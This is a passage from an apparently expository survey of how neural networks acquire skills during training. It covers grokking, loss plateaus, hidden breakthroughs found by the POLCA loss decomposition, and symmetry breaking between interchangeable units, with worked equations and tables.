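*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantisation model usually underestimates this exponent, and proposes a "Domino" model in which skills are learned one after another, so the number of skills learned grows in proportion to training time. For the Pythia models, however, the quantisation model overestimates the exponent. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for model size, from which the quantisation model predicts 0.077 for training steps, but the training curves gave only 0.037 to 0.06.

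"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also compares the losses of individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size. For most, it improved at several sizes, and the paper interprets these as tokens that depend on several skills. That interpretation may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since enough small skills can produce a close approximation of any smooth curve. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, because there was only one run per model size.

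The quantisation model assumes that skills arrive abruptly. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proved that they do in a simplified setting, where a student network learns from a teacher whose output is a sum of $P$ units. Each teacher unit responds to one direction in the input and has a strength $a_p$. Because of how the units respond, a student unit gets very little signal until it already points partly in the right direction.

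Let $m$ be the squared cosine of the angle between a student unit and the direction it is learning. For one such response, a fourth-degree polynomial, the early growth is approximately

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=8a\,m^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m(t)=\frac{1}{1/m(0)-8at}.$$

With $a=1$ and $m(0)=0.001$, the formula diverges at time 125. $m$ is still only 0.002 halfway to that time, 0.01 after 90 percent of it and 0.1 after 99 percent. The formula holds only while $m$ is small, but the unit then reaches $m=1$ comparatively quickly. This change is even more abrupt than the escape from the saddle in the two-weight network, where the weights grew exponentially, because here the growth rate itself rises as the unit turns towards its target.

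If all units start equally well aligned, the student learns direction $p$ at a time proportional to $1/a_p$, and the loss then drops by an amount proportional to $a_p^2$. Suppose the strengths are $a_p=p^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>\tfrac12$. After $n$ directions the remaining loss is roughly proportional to $n^{1-2\beta}$, and the time is proportional to $n^\beta$. Together these give

$$L(t)\propto t^{-(2\beta-1)/\beta},$$

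or an exponent of 0.75 for $\beta=0.8$.

The hard part of the proof is showing that learning one direction does not interfere with learning another. Student units that start with tiny weights hardly affect one another. Once a unit has learned its direction, that part of the error disappears and no longer pulls other units toward that direction. The theorem requires perpendicular directions, far fewer directions than input dimensions, very small starting weights and enough student units. Ren and colleagues also ran simulations with 1,024 directions in 2,048 dimensions, which is well outside the theorem's limit on the number of directions. They still got a smooth power law, and the best loss for a given amount of computation fell only slightly faster than the theory predicts.

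### Gains and losses that cancel

In real training, unlike in the examples so far, many things get worse along the way. Pythia 160M's accuracy on the repeated-name sentences dipped below chance while its average loss was falling quickly.

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how much of this movement cancels. Let $\Delta\ell_i$ be the change in the loss on token $i$ between two checkpoints. Their measure of destructive interference is

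$$D=1-\frac{\left|\sum_i\Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i|\Delta\ell_i|}.$$

If every token improves, $D$ is 0. If 60 of 100 tokens improve by 0.1 and the other 40 get worse by 0.1, the net improvement is 2 and the total change is 10, so $D$ is 0.8. The average loss then falls by only 0.02, although every token's loss changed by 0.1.

They trained language models with 14 to 472 million weights and compared checkpoints at step $t$ with checkpoints at step $2t$. Early in training, around step 5,000, the improvement in the average loss slowed sharply. Over the same period $D$ rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, so the part of the movement that did not cancel out fell from 50 to 5 percent, which accounts for a tenfold slowdown. The average size of the changes on individual tokens also fell, but only by a factor of 1.5. If all the changes were the same size, a $D$ of 0.95 would mean that 52.5 percent of tokens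 improve and 47.5 percent get worse.

Mircea and colleagues attribute the cancellation to gradients that increasingly push the weights in opposite directions for different tokens. After the slowdown, larger models had less interference, perhaps because they have more directions in which predictions for many tokens can improve together.

This much opposing movement could easily hide a sudden gain on one kind of text. But a high $D$ does not show that any of the changes were sudden, because slow drifts in opposite directions, or losses that jitter up and down, would give the same value. Some of the movement is probably jitter, because $D$ was lower between checkpoints that were further apart.

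### Reorganisation behind a constant loss

A network's weights can also change a great deal without changing its predictions. In the two-weight network, the loss is zero whenever $uv=1$, so the loss curve would stay flat if the weights moved from $(1,\,1)$ to $(10,\,0.1)$ while keeping $uv=1$.

Another example is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This is clock arithmetic with 113 hours, so $100+20$ gives 7. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing, using weight decay, which constantly pulls all weights towards zero. The network soon got every training pair right, but it took around 10,000 passes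 over the training data (epochs) to do well on the test pairs.

They then worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number on a circle and adds by rotation, using five different frequencies. Leaving aside the weights on each term, its score for a possible answer $c$ is

$$\sum_{k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\}}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right).$$

For $100+20$, every cosine is 1 at $c=7$, so the score is 5. At $c=8$ the waves mostly cancel and the score is about −2. Two experiments give strong evidence that the network works this way. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output raised the loss considerably, and removing everything except the five reduced it by 70 percent.

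Knowing this, Nanda and colleagues went back through the checkpoints with two progress measures, which track how far a mechanism has developed before it affects behaviour. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, and measures how well the general method works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, and measures how well the network can do by memorisation.

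| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs in the middle of training, the training loss hardly moved while the network gradually replaced memorisation with a general method. A network's mechanism can therefore change almost completely while its loss stays flat, although the change in this case was not abrupt.

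The test loss stayed flat over the same period, even though the network was learning a general method that would solve the test pairs. Nanda and colleagues attribute the later drop to the removal of the memorised solution, which had been spoiling the answers to new pairs. They explain that the general method needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it and then removes the memorised part. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, their networks did not grok. With enough training data, the gap between training and test loss vanished, and both dropped sharply together.

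*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applied the same two measures to other group operations (rules for combining elements, of which clock addition is one) and found the same three phases. It also notes that a measure built from one mechanism may not work on other tasks. Calculating restricted loss requires knowing the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues learned only by studying the finished network, so they could not have predicted when the test loss would drop. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all evidence that internal changes give early warning of new behaviour is also retrospective. They add that nobody has shown that the quantitative results on grokking transfer to large-scale pretraining, where models see far more data and repeat much less of it.

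### Slow progress on a plateau

Loss can also plateau and then drop suddenly when there is nothing to memorise. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a small transformer on fresh random sequences at every step, so training and test loss were practically the same. Each sequence had 16 numbers between 1 and 16. The model had to copy the first number, then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The model had one layer and one attention head without softmax, so softmax could not have made the learning look sudden.

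Within about 50 steps, the model could copy the first number but did badly on the sums. It mostly repeated itself, with around 80 percent of its outputs the same as the next one, compared with about 6 percent in correct answers. The internal vectors at different output positions also became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95.

Meanwhile, the attention was improving. To produce a sum, the head has to read from exactly two positions. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention, by absolute value, on the correct positions. It rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8 throughout training and was already climbing noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling.

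They also checked that attention was slowing the model's learning. When they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start, the model learned faster and its internal vectors reached a similarity of only about 0.6. Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened the plateau. In another test, they took the embeddings and the query and key weights from a finished model, froze them, and trained the rest from scratch. The plateau almost disappeared, but it remained when they froze the finished feed-forward block instead. Slow learning of attention therefore causes much of the delay on this task, though Gopalani and Hu do not know why it is slow.

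Some of these symptoms appear in real language models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the similarity between internal vectors rose from 0.4–0.65 at the start of training to over 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it was 0.93 at step 150 and had fallen to 0.43 by step 600. This confirms that the early collapse is common, but Gopalani and Hu measured attention improving during a loss plateau only in small models, not in these.

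Naidu, Wang and colleagues looked for hidden progress in a wider range of problems in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026). They trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition, multiplication and graph search, in 18,544 runs with different amounts of computation. In six of the tasks, as computation increased, the best loss for a given amount stayed flat or fell slowly over a wide range, then dropped quickly. Single training runs showed the same pattern.

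For these tasks, Naidu and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a piece of information from a model's internal vectors. In binary addition, for example, a probe might detect the carry, the 1 that passes to the next column when a column's sum exceeds 1. Well before the task loss fell, probes could read some of this information better than they could in untrained networks. Naidu and colleagues call these early signs quiet features.

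They suggest that the loss stays flat because the tasks are all-or-nothing, and binary addition makes this easy to see. Each output bit depends on two input bits and a carry, and it is 1 exactly when an odd number of the three are 1. A model that knows two of them perfectly and nothing about the third can only guess, so its loss stays at $\ln 2\approx0.693$. Suppose instead that the model has an independent, noisy copy of each of the three bits, and that the copies steadily become more reliable:

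| Chance that each copy is right | Chance that the output bit is right | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.685 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.556 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.133 |

Halfway from guessing to certainty, the loss has fallen by only about 1 percent, and most of the drop comes at the end. The task itself combines gradual improvements into a sudden one. The all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised is not the cause, because this loss is a continuous metric.

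A probe can find information that a model never uses. To check for this, Naidu and colleagues removed the direction that the probe had found from the model's internal vectors, and compared the damage with that from removing a random direction. For addition, the differences in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Information removed | 16-bit numbers | 32-bit numbers | 64-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
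| Carry | −41.2 | −50.4 | −75.1 |
| Next bit of the first number | 0.0 | −92.7 | −6.4 |

The results for the carry are convincing, but those for the next bit are erratic, perhaps because some models keep several copies of it. Multiplication showed a similar split, with a drop of 20 points for the carry and almost none for the next bit. In breadth-first search, a way of exploring a graph, removing the list of nodes still to visit caused a drop of 44 points.

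Accuracy can fall by 93 points only in a model that already solves the task, so these experiments show that the information matters to the finished model. They don't show that the early, quiet version helped cause the drop in the loss. Many quiet features became harder to read with probes after the drop, so the two versions may differ. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the models may have switched to another representation.

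### Smooth curves without hidden jumps

Barez and colleagues warn that a loss curve with no bump is not evidence that no transition took place. It is not evidence that one did, either. Take the skills from the quantisation model, with the same frequencies $p_k$, but let the loss on each one decay gradually from the first step, as $e^{-p_kt}$. No skill has a plateau or a sudden drop. The average loss is

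$$\sum_k p_k\,e^{-p_kt},$$

and for large $t$ it is proportional to $t^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, exactly the power that the sharp drops produced. With $\alpha=0.4$, the two versions compare as follows:

| Time | Average loss if skill $k$ drops from 1 to 0 at $t=1/p_k$ | Average loss if every skill decays gradually |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.155 | 0.139 |
| 100,000 | 0.041 | 0.037 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

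The gradual version is about 10 percent lower throughout. Anyone who fits a power law to the curve would absorb that difference into the constant and could not tell the two versions apart.

Linear models learn through this kind of gradual decay under gradient flow. Ren and colleagues note that the exponent they derive for sample size also matches earlier results for linear models, although the mechanism is different. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they accept that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation for language models.

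To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to look at the loss on individual tokens instead of the average. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues, who tracked the loss on one million tokens from outside the training data through five pretraining runs. The loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly, and these changes recurred at consistent points in different runs. Random noise would not produce this consistency, though a shared learning-rate schedule could.

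## Finding hidden changes by splitting the loss

Measuring the loss on each token separately avoids averaging over a dataset, but the loss on a single token can still combine several changes. To predict one digit of a sum, for example, a model has to identify which column it has reached and whether to carry. If it learns these skills suddenly but at different times, the token's loss may still fall smoothly. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore split the loss by direction in weight space as well as by token, using a method they call Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA).

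### Slope times movement

POLCA extends an earlier method, loss change allocation, which Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, introduced to find out which weights make the loss fall. Over a small step, the change in the loss is roughly each weight's slope times its movement, added up over all the weights:

$$L(w_{t+1})-L(w_t)\approx\sum_j\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}\,(w_{t+1,j}-w_{t,j}).$$

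Each term is one weight's share of the change in loss, and a negative share means the weight helped reduce the loss. The shares are very noisy. In the image classifiers that Lan and colleagues trained, only 50 to 58 percent of the weights helped in an average step, and in one network the typical weight reversed direction about every seven steps.

POLCA calculates shares for each token $x$ separately, and replaces single weights with directions $b$ of length 1 that can combine many weights. To first order, the share is

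$$\bigl(b\cdot\nabla\ell(x;w_t)\bigr)\,\bigl(b\cdot(w_{t+1}-w_t)\bigr).$$

Take a model with two weights that outputs $2w_1-w_2$ for some example, and suppose the output is 1 below its target. With a loss of half the squared error, the loss is 0.5 and its slopes are −2 for $w_1$ and 1 for $w_2$. The next training step, which also has to serve other examples, moves the weights by $(0.03,\,0.05)$. Using the two diagonals as directions gives:

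| Direction | Slope along it | Movement along it | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,1)/\sqrt2$ | −0.707 | 0.0566 | −0.0400 |
| $(1,\,-1)/\sqrt2$ | −2.121 | −0.0141 | +0.0300 |

Movement along the first diagonal lowered the loss, and movement along the second reversed three quarters of that reduction. The ordinary loss shows only the net fall of about 0.01.

The exact fall is 0.00995, because the slope changes during the step. POLCA corrects for this with a second-order term, $\tfrac12\lambda\,(b\cdot(w_{t+1}-w_t))^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature of the token's loss along $b$. Calculating $\lambda$ for every token would take too much computation, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it from the curvature for the whole dataset and from how much the token's slope changed. In effect, this replaces the slope at the start of the step with the average of the slopes at the start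 and the end. The shares above become −0.03980 and +0.02985, which add up to −0.00995.

A token's projected loss for one direction is the sum of its shares along that direction since the start of training. It starts at zero and falls whenever movement along the direction lowers the token's loss.

### Choosing the directions and grouping the curves

The directions are eigenvectors of the Hessian. At the first checkpoint, Kangaslahti and colleagues take the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction in which the average loss curves upwards most. At each later checkpoint, they remove the directions they already have and then take the top eigenvector of what remains, so all the directions are perpendicular to one another.

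They chose this basis partly because *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) found that the gradient soon lies mostly along a few top eigenvectors. But a large gradient along a direction doesn't guarantee that training lowers the loss by moving along it. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) discusses a 2024 result by Song and colleagues, in which updates restricted to the top directions often failed to lower the loss, while updates in all the other directions did. The weights may mostly swing back and forth along the steepest directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore discard any direction along which the average projected loss rises over the whole run.

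POLCA can also miss the direction along which the weights escape in the two-weight network from the saddle-point example. This direction, $u=v$, has negative curvature at first, so it ranks last. It becomes the top direction only when both weights exceed 0.71, after the loss has fallen by three quarters. POLCA applies every direction to the entire run, so it could still reveal the escape afterwards, but only if a later checkpoint adds $u=v$ to the basis.

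The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then groups tokens whose projected losses have similar curves, separately for each direction, and leaves out tokens that fit no group. A token can therefore belong to different clusters along different directions, as it should if predicting it requires several skills.

### Carrying in three-digit addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried POLCA on a task with known skills. They trained a three-layer transformer with about 9 million weights to add two three-digit numbers. Each answer has four digits, and each digit may receive a carry from the column to its right. In $907+526=1433$, for example, the thousands and tens digits receive one. The researchers followed 5,000 answer digits through 10,000 training steps, measuring every 20 steps and adding a new direction every 200, for a total of 50 directions.

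Clustering the ordinary loss curves produced two groups, which mostly reflected the position of the digit. At most 51 percent of the digits in either group involved a carry. That is not much better than no sorting, because about 39 percent of all answer digits receive a carry if the numbers are spread evenly from 100 to 999. POLCA's best cluster was 97 percent carries and contained 74 percent of the carries that it assigned to any cluster.

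This comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because it takes POLCA's best cluster from up to 50 directions, while clustering on the ordinary loss gave only two clusters. Kangaslahti and colleagues also tuned the clustering settings on this task. But luck can't explain the result, since every cluster had at least 150 digits and even the third-best was 90 percent carries. The researchers also excluded clusters that were mostly carries into the thousands column, which are easy to find because the model only has to choose between 0 and 1 there.

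The average loss had flattened by step 1,000. After that point, 35.5 percent of the POLCA clusters had a change that met the definition of a hidden breakthrough, and none of the ordinary-loss clusters did. The learning rate was constant after the first 100 steps, so its schedule cannot have caused these late changes, as it could have in the Pythia runs.

### Grammatical clusters in Wikipedia

Ordinary language has no such list of skills to check against. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million weights on about 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 test tokens along 30 directions. They dropped four of the directions because the average projected loss along them rose.

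To describe the clusters, the researchers used a program to tag the part of speech of each token and the three before it. A cluster got a simple label if one or two tags covered at least 70 percent of its examples at any of these four positions. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one such cluster. The researchers then refined the labels by hand, using the ten examples nearest the centre of each cluster.

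Some of the clusters are:

| Direction | Clusters |
|---|---|
| 10 | Punctuation after a noun phrase; nouns inside a noun phrase; the word "of" |
| 13 | Words such as "from" after a sentence's first clause; commas after a parenthetical phrase; repeated line breaks |
| 23 | Appositives (noun phrases that rename the noun before them); other phrases after a comma; repeated line breaks |
| 28 | Verbs or nouns in the opening phrase of a sentence; padding |

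Clustering the ordinary loss curves gave just two groups, padding and the continuations of nouns that span several tokens. Neither showed breakthroughs except very early in training. Padding is blank filler that brings short texts up to a standard length, so we learn little about language from that group.

These labels are less certain than the ones for carrying. A random group of tokens would rarely get a simple label, so the clusters have structure, but the researchers chose the final wording after seeing the examples. The examples near the centre of the appositive cluster include "A diaeresis, a type of diacritic", which fits perfectly, and the title of an Air Force manual, which fits only loosely. The automatic labels can describe only grammar, so Kangaslahti and colleagues expect that they missed other kinds of skill.

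The changes are also small. In the appositive example, the projected losses move by roughly 0.1, on tokens whose ordinary loss starts near 10. A drop of 0.1 in loss multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 1.1. For Wikipedia, Kangaslahti and colleagues rely on plots of selected directions and do not report what percentage of all clusters have hidden breakthroughs.

### Does the break belong to the model or to the basis?

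A projected loss can bend sharply only if the slope or the movement along that direction changes sharply, so a break reflects a real event in training. But the event may be a turn in the path through weight space, not a sudden gain in ability. Suppose the loss is $-(w_1+w_2)$, and training increases $w_1$ at a steady speed for a while, then switches to increasing $w_2$ at the same speed. The total loss falls in a straight line. If we split it by individual weights, both projected losses have a sharp kink at the switch, where one stops falling and the other starts. These kinks disappear if we split the same loss along the diagonals $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, because the projected loss falls steadily along the first and stays at zero along the second.

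Kangaslahti and colleagues tested several alternatives on the addition task:

| Curves used for clustering | Carries in the best cluster | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss change allocation, 50 largest weights | 79% | 1.9% |
| POLCA, random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| POLCA, checkpoints in shuffled order | 86% | 30.4% |
| POLCA without the second-order term | 95% | 30.7% |
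| POLCA | 97% | 35.5% |

Random directions separate the carries almost as well as the Hessian directions do, so the choice of basis matters little for finding the concept. But almost all the hidden breakthroughs disappear with random directions, so the evidence that the changes are sudden depends heavily on the basis.

One explanation is that a random direction mixes small movements along millions of others, which averages the breaks away again. Another is that the loss jitters along the Hessian directions, and even a tiny bend can count as a hidden breakthrough. If a projected loss only jitters, its sharpest bend is equally likely to come at any of the 10,000 steps. The average over a cluster is then around step 5,000, which is well past step 1,000, so the cluster counts as having a hidden breakthrough. The plots for the first two directions show clear changes, but the 35.5 percent covers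 all the clusters, and Kangaslahti and colleagues do not compare it with what jitter alone would produce. Adding the second-order term also raises the figure by almost five points, even though they found that this term barely alters the curves.

Some clusters also mirror each other. Along direction 23, the projected loss of the appositives tends to fall when that of the other phrases after commas rises, and vice versa. This happens whenever the two groups have slopes of opposite sign, since any movement that helps one then hurts the other. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trace oscillations in training to groups of examples that pull in opposite directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that such groups need competing skills. A simpler possibility is that the mirrored curves reflect a single adjustable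 preference for what follows a comma, rather than two breakthroughs, and that the weights swing back and forth until other changes let the model tell the two contexts apart.

The clusters also leave out about half the data. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues discard every token whose projected loss rises overall, on average 2,361 of the 5,000 digits and 6,656 of the 12,600 Wikipedia tokens. A rising projected loss means that movement along that direction made the model's prediction of the token worse, which conflicts with their interpretation that any one direction is irrelevant to many examples. The filter also ensures that every remaining curve ends lower than it began, so the general decline is not evidence of learning. The differences in timing and shape between clusters are more informative.

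A more direct test would move the finished model's weights back along one direction and check whether the model stops carrying correctly but still does the rest of the addition. Dahiya and Blondin did something similar with L8H9 when they copied that head's final weights into an earlier model. Kangaslahti and colleagues do not report such a test. Without one, POLCA provides good evidence that tokens requiring the same skill have similar training histories, but weaker evidence that the model acquired the skill suddenly.

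### The cost for larger models

Each direction contains one number per weight, so 50 directions for a model with 7 billion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes at four bytes per number. POLCA also needs the slope of every token's loss along every direction at every checkpoint, or 125 million slopes even for the addition task. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest using directions that take less computation to find. Their comparison implies that random directions would still find groups of related tokens but miss most of the late breaks.

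The spacing of checkpoints may be a harder problem. The total change in the loss depends only on where a step starts and ends, but each direction's share also depends on the route between them. Suppose the loss is $w_1w_2$ and both weights go from 0 to 1. If they rise together, each accounts for half of the increase. If $w_1$ reaches 1 before $w_2$ starts to rise, $w_2$ accounts for all of the increase, because the loss stays at zero while only $w_1$ moves. This matters little with checkpoints 20 steps apart. Pythia's checkpoints are a thousand steps apart, so the route between them is unknown and the shares could be badly wrong. Lan and colleagues measured at every training step and added further points within a step wherever the error was too large, which is practical only for small models.

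### Starting from a known skill

Most research on abrupt changes is top-down. Researchers choose a skill, such as completing sentences with a repeated name, and measure it at each checkpoint. This takes much less compute than POLCA, and because the test is fixed in advance, it can give a clear negative result. However, it can only detect changes in skills that researchers thought to test.

Even the right labels don't always reveal a hidden change. When Kangaslahti and colleagues separated the digits by whether they received a carry, the ordinary loss curves were hard to tell apart. A top-down study would have needed a better measure, such as the probes that Naidu and colleagues used for carries. Researchers could also combine the two approaches by using a cluster from one run to suggest a skill, then defining that skill and testing it on new text and other random seeds.

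### Hidden states of the whole network

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) look for stages of training without using examples or skills. Their method, which van der Wal and colleagues later used to divide the Pythia runs into five states, reduces each checkpoint to 14 numbers that describe the weights and fits a hidden Markov model to them. In this model, training moves between a few hidden states, each with its own typical values for the 14 numbers, and the chance of entering a state depends only on the current state.

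The method is most useful for comparing runs. Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks on clock addition, the task Nanda and colleagues used to study grokking, and found that the runs took different routes through the states. Some passed through optional states associated with slower learning, which Hu and colleagues call detours. The share of time spent in each state accounted for 98 percent of the variation in when the networks learned to generalise, but this is partly expected, because a slow run has to spend its extra time in some state. Experiments that changed the training give stronger evidence. With layer normalisation (which rescales the internal vectors) and smaller batches, the networks learned about 30 times faster and all took the same route. The detours therefore came from the training set-up rather than the task.

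An unusual sequence of states can be a sign that a language model's training is going wrong. The two Pythia 410M runs with loss spikes left the usual sequence long before their test scores fell. But van der Wal and colleagues could reliably predict a run's final performance only after 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, too late to save much computation.

It is also unclear what the states represent. Like the local learning coefficient, another measure used to detect stages, they describe the network as a whole and do not identify what it has learned. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models on the same text in different orders. Sorting by word frequency, for example, put more computer code early and more web pages late. When they fitted one five-state model to all the runs of the 14M-parameter model, every order went through the same sequence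 of states, though for different lengths of time. If the states marked particular things the model had learned, such different orders should have changed the sequence. The states more likely reflect the general growth of the weights, or the learning-rate schedule that all the runs shared.

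## Interchangeable units and how training makes them differ

Methods like POLCA can locate an abrupt change, but they don't explain why one attention head changes and its neighbours don't. The architecture gives head 9 in layer 8 of Pythia 160M no special role, so the head's later role in suppressing repeated names must come from its random starting weights and from training. Interchangeable units can stay alike for a long time and then quickly become different, so this process is a plausible cause of some abrupt changes.

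### Permutation symmetry

Zhang and colleagues use one formula for layers of neurons, of attention heads and of convolutional kernels (small filters that a network slides across an image). A layer with $H$ units computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{H}\phi(x;w_i)\,v_i .$$

The weights $w_i$ determine what unit $i$ responds to, and $v_i$ determine what it outputs. For a neuron, $\phi$ applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the inputs. For a head, $w_i$ contains the query and key weights, and $v_i$ combines the value and output weights.

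Any two interchangeable units, such as two heads in the same layer, can swap all their weights without changing the model's output. This property is called permutation symmetry. Twelve heads can be ordered in 479,001,600 ways, so a model with twelve such layers has about $10^{104}$ settings of its weights that differ only in the order of the heads and have the same loss. A head's number is therefore arbitrary, and the head that suppresses repeated names is number 9 in only one twelfth of these settings.

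The symmetry also has a consequence for training. Let $L(a,b)$ be the loss when unit 1 has weights $a$ and unit 2 has weights $b$, with the rest of the network fixed. Because swapping the units changes nothing, $L(a,b)=L(b,a)$. Now differentiate both sides with respect to $a$. On the left, $a$ is in the first slot, and on the right it is in the second, so

$$\partial_1L(a,b)=\partial_2L(b,a).$$

Setting $b=a$ gives $\partial_1L(a,a)=\partial_2L(a,a)$, so two units with identical weights have identical gradients. Gradient descent moves both by the same amount, so they are still identical after the step and, by induction, after every later step.

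Separating the two units requires something that treats them differently, such as dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Batch noise doesn't separate them, because both units are trained on the same batch and the proof holds for the loss on any batch. AdamW doesn't either, because it calculates both updates from identical gradient histories.

Two identical units compute the same function as one unit with twice the output weight, so the network is effectively narrower than its number of units suggests. Zhang and colleagues call the set of all such weight settings an invariant manifold, meaning a region that gradient flow cannot leave once it is inside. Real networks start from random weights and are never exactly on this manifold, so the important question for them is whether training makes nearly identical units more or less alike.

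### Rotations inside a head, and symmetries of the data

A single attention head has a symmetry of its own, because multiplying its $W_Q$ and $W_K$ by the same rotation matrix changes its weights but not its behaviour. The head's attention scores depend only on the dot products of queries and keys, which stay the same when both vectors turn through the same angle. For example, the query $(2,\,0)$ and the key $(1.5,\,1)$ have a dot product of 3. After a quarter turn they become $(0,\,2)$ and $(-1,\,1.5)$, and their dot product is still 3.

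A rotation can be arbitrarily small, unlike a swap of two heads, so it creates directions in weight space along which the loss is flat. Moving along these directions doesn't change what the head does, so removing this symmetry doesn't by itself make one head work differently from another.

The data can have symmetries too. Chlon and Chlon (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity*, consider a head that has to compare two directions in three-dimensional space. Rotating both directions together leaves the angle between them unchanged, so a perfect head would give the same score before and after. The cosine of the angle is $x_1y_1+x_2y_2+x_3y_3$, which takes three products. A head whose queries and keys each contain only two numbers can at best compute $x_1y_1+x_2y_2$, or a rotated copy of it, so it leaves out one axis.

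They proved how much a head loses by staying symmetric when it learns such scores by minimising squared error. In one example, the useful directions come in tied groups of one, three and five. A head with six dimensions has room for the first four directions and two of the next five. A symmetric head must include all of a group or none of it, so it captures 2.92 units of signal instead of 3.64. Trained heads broke the rotational symmetry at exactly the dimensions the theory predicts.

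A trained head that treats equivalent inputs differently may be too small to cover every direction. This can look like specialisation, because the head covers some directions and ignores others, but a lone head would do the same with no other heads to differ from.

### How two nearly identical units separate

Let $u$ measure the difference between two units, scaled so that $u=0$ when they are identical and $u=1$ or $-1$ when they have fully specialised. Swapping the units turns $u$ into $-u$. Since the names of the units can't affect the dynamics, the equation for $u$ can contain only odd powers. The simplest such equation that moves away from 0 and stops at $\pm1$ is

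$$\frac{du}{dt}=c\,u\,(1-u^2),$$

where $c$ is the rate at which a small difference grows. A negative $c$ would mean that the units merge. With a positive $c$, this is the two-weight network's equation with a different clock, so the earlier solution still holds with $ct$ in place of $t$. For $c=0.1$, three starting differences give:

| Starting difference $u_0$ | Time when $u^2=0.1$ | Time when $u^2=0.5$ | Time when $u^2=0.9$ | Rise from 10% to 90% |
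|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 23 | 34 | 22 |
| 0.001 | 58 | 69 | 80 | 22 |
| 0.000001 | 127 | 138 | 149 | 22 |

The wait before the rise is roughly $\ln(1/u_0)/c$, so reducing the starting value $u_0$ from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles it. The rise itself takes $\ln 9/c$ wherever the units start.

As in the two-weight network, the loss depends on the square of a small quantity, here the difference $u$, so a loss curve shows only the end of its growth. Starting from 0.001, $u$ grows a hundredfold to 0.1 by time 46, but $u^2$ is then only 0.01.

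The logarithm also limits how long the wait can be relative to the rise. For the wait to be ten times as long, the starting difference has to be about $3\times10^{-10}$. The calculation treats $c$ as constant, but in a deep network a head may have nothing useful to specialise in until an earlier layer supplies the right information. At that point $c$ would switch from zero or negative to positive, so the length of the plateau would depend mainly on the earlier layer.

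### The symmetric plateau in committee machines

Physicists found this pattern in the 1990s in soft committee machines, the student and teacher networks in which Biehl and colleagues located a strict phase transition. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla gave the student a new random example at every step. They let the number of inputs $N$ go to infinity, so that the noise averages out and the overlaps between weight vectors obey exact differential equations. Time in these equations is the number of examples divided by $N$.

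With three units in each network, the student's units soon reached nearly the same overlap, about 0.26, with every teacher unit, so each pointed towards the average of the three teacher directions. A student that always outputs zero has an error of 0.5. Pointing towards the average reduces this to about 0.02, which removes 96 percent of the error without any specialisation. The error stayed there for a long time. Eventually each student unit turned towards a different teacher unit, and the error fell to zero. Which student unit matched which teacher unit depended on the small differences at the start.

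Saad and Solla worked out how the student leaves the plateau. Each unit's overlap with one teacher unit grows by a small amount $r$, while its overlap with each of the others shrinks by $r/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of units. To first order this doesn't change the error at all, which is why the loss curve gives no warning. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the difference grows by a factor of $e\approx2.7$ in a time of $\tau/\eta$, with

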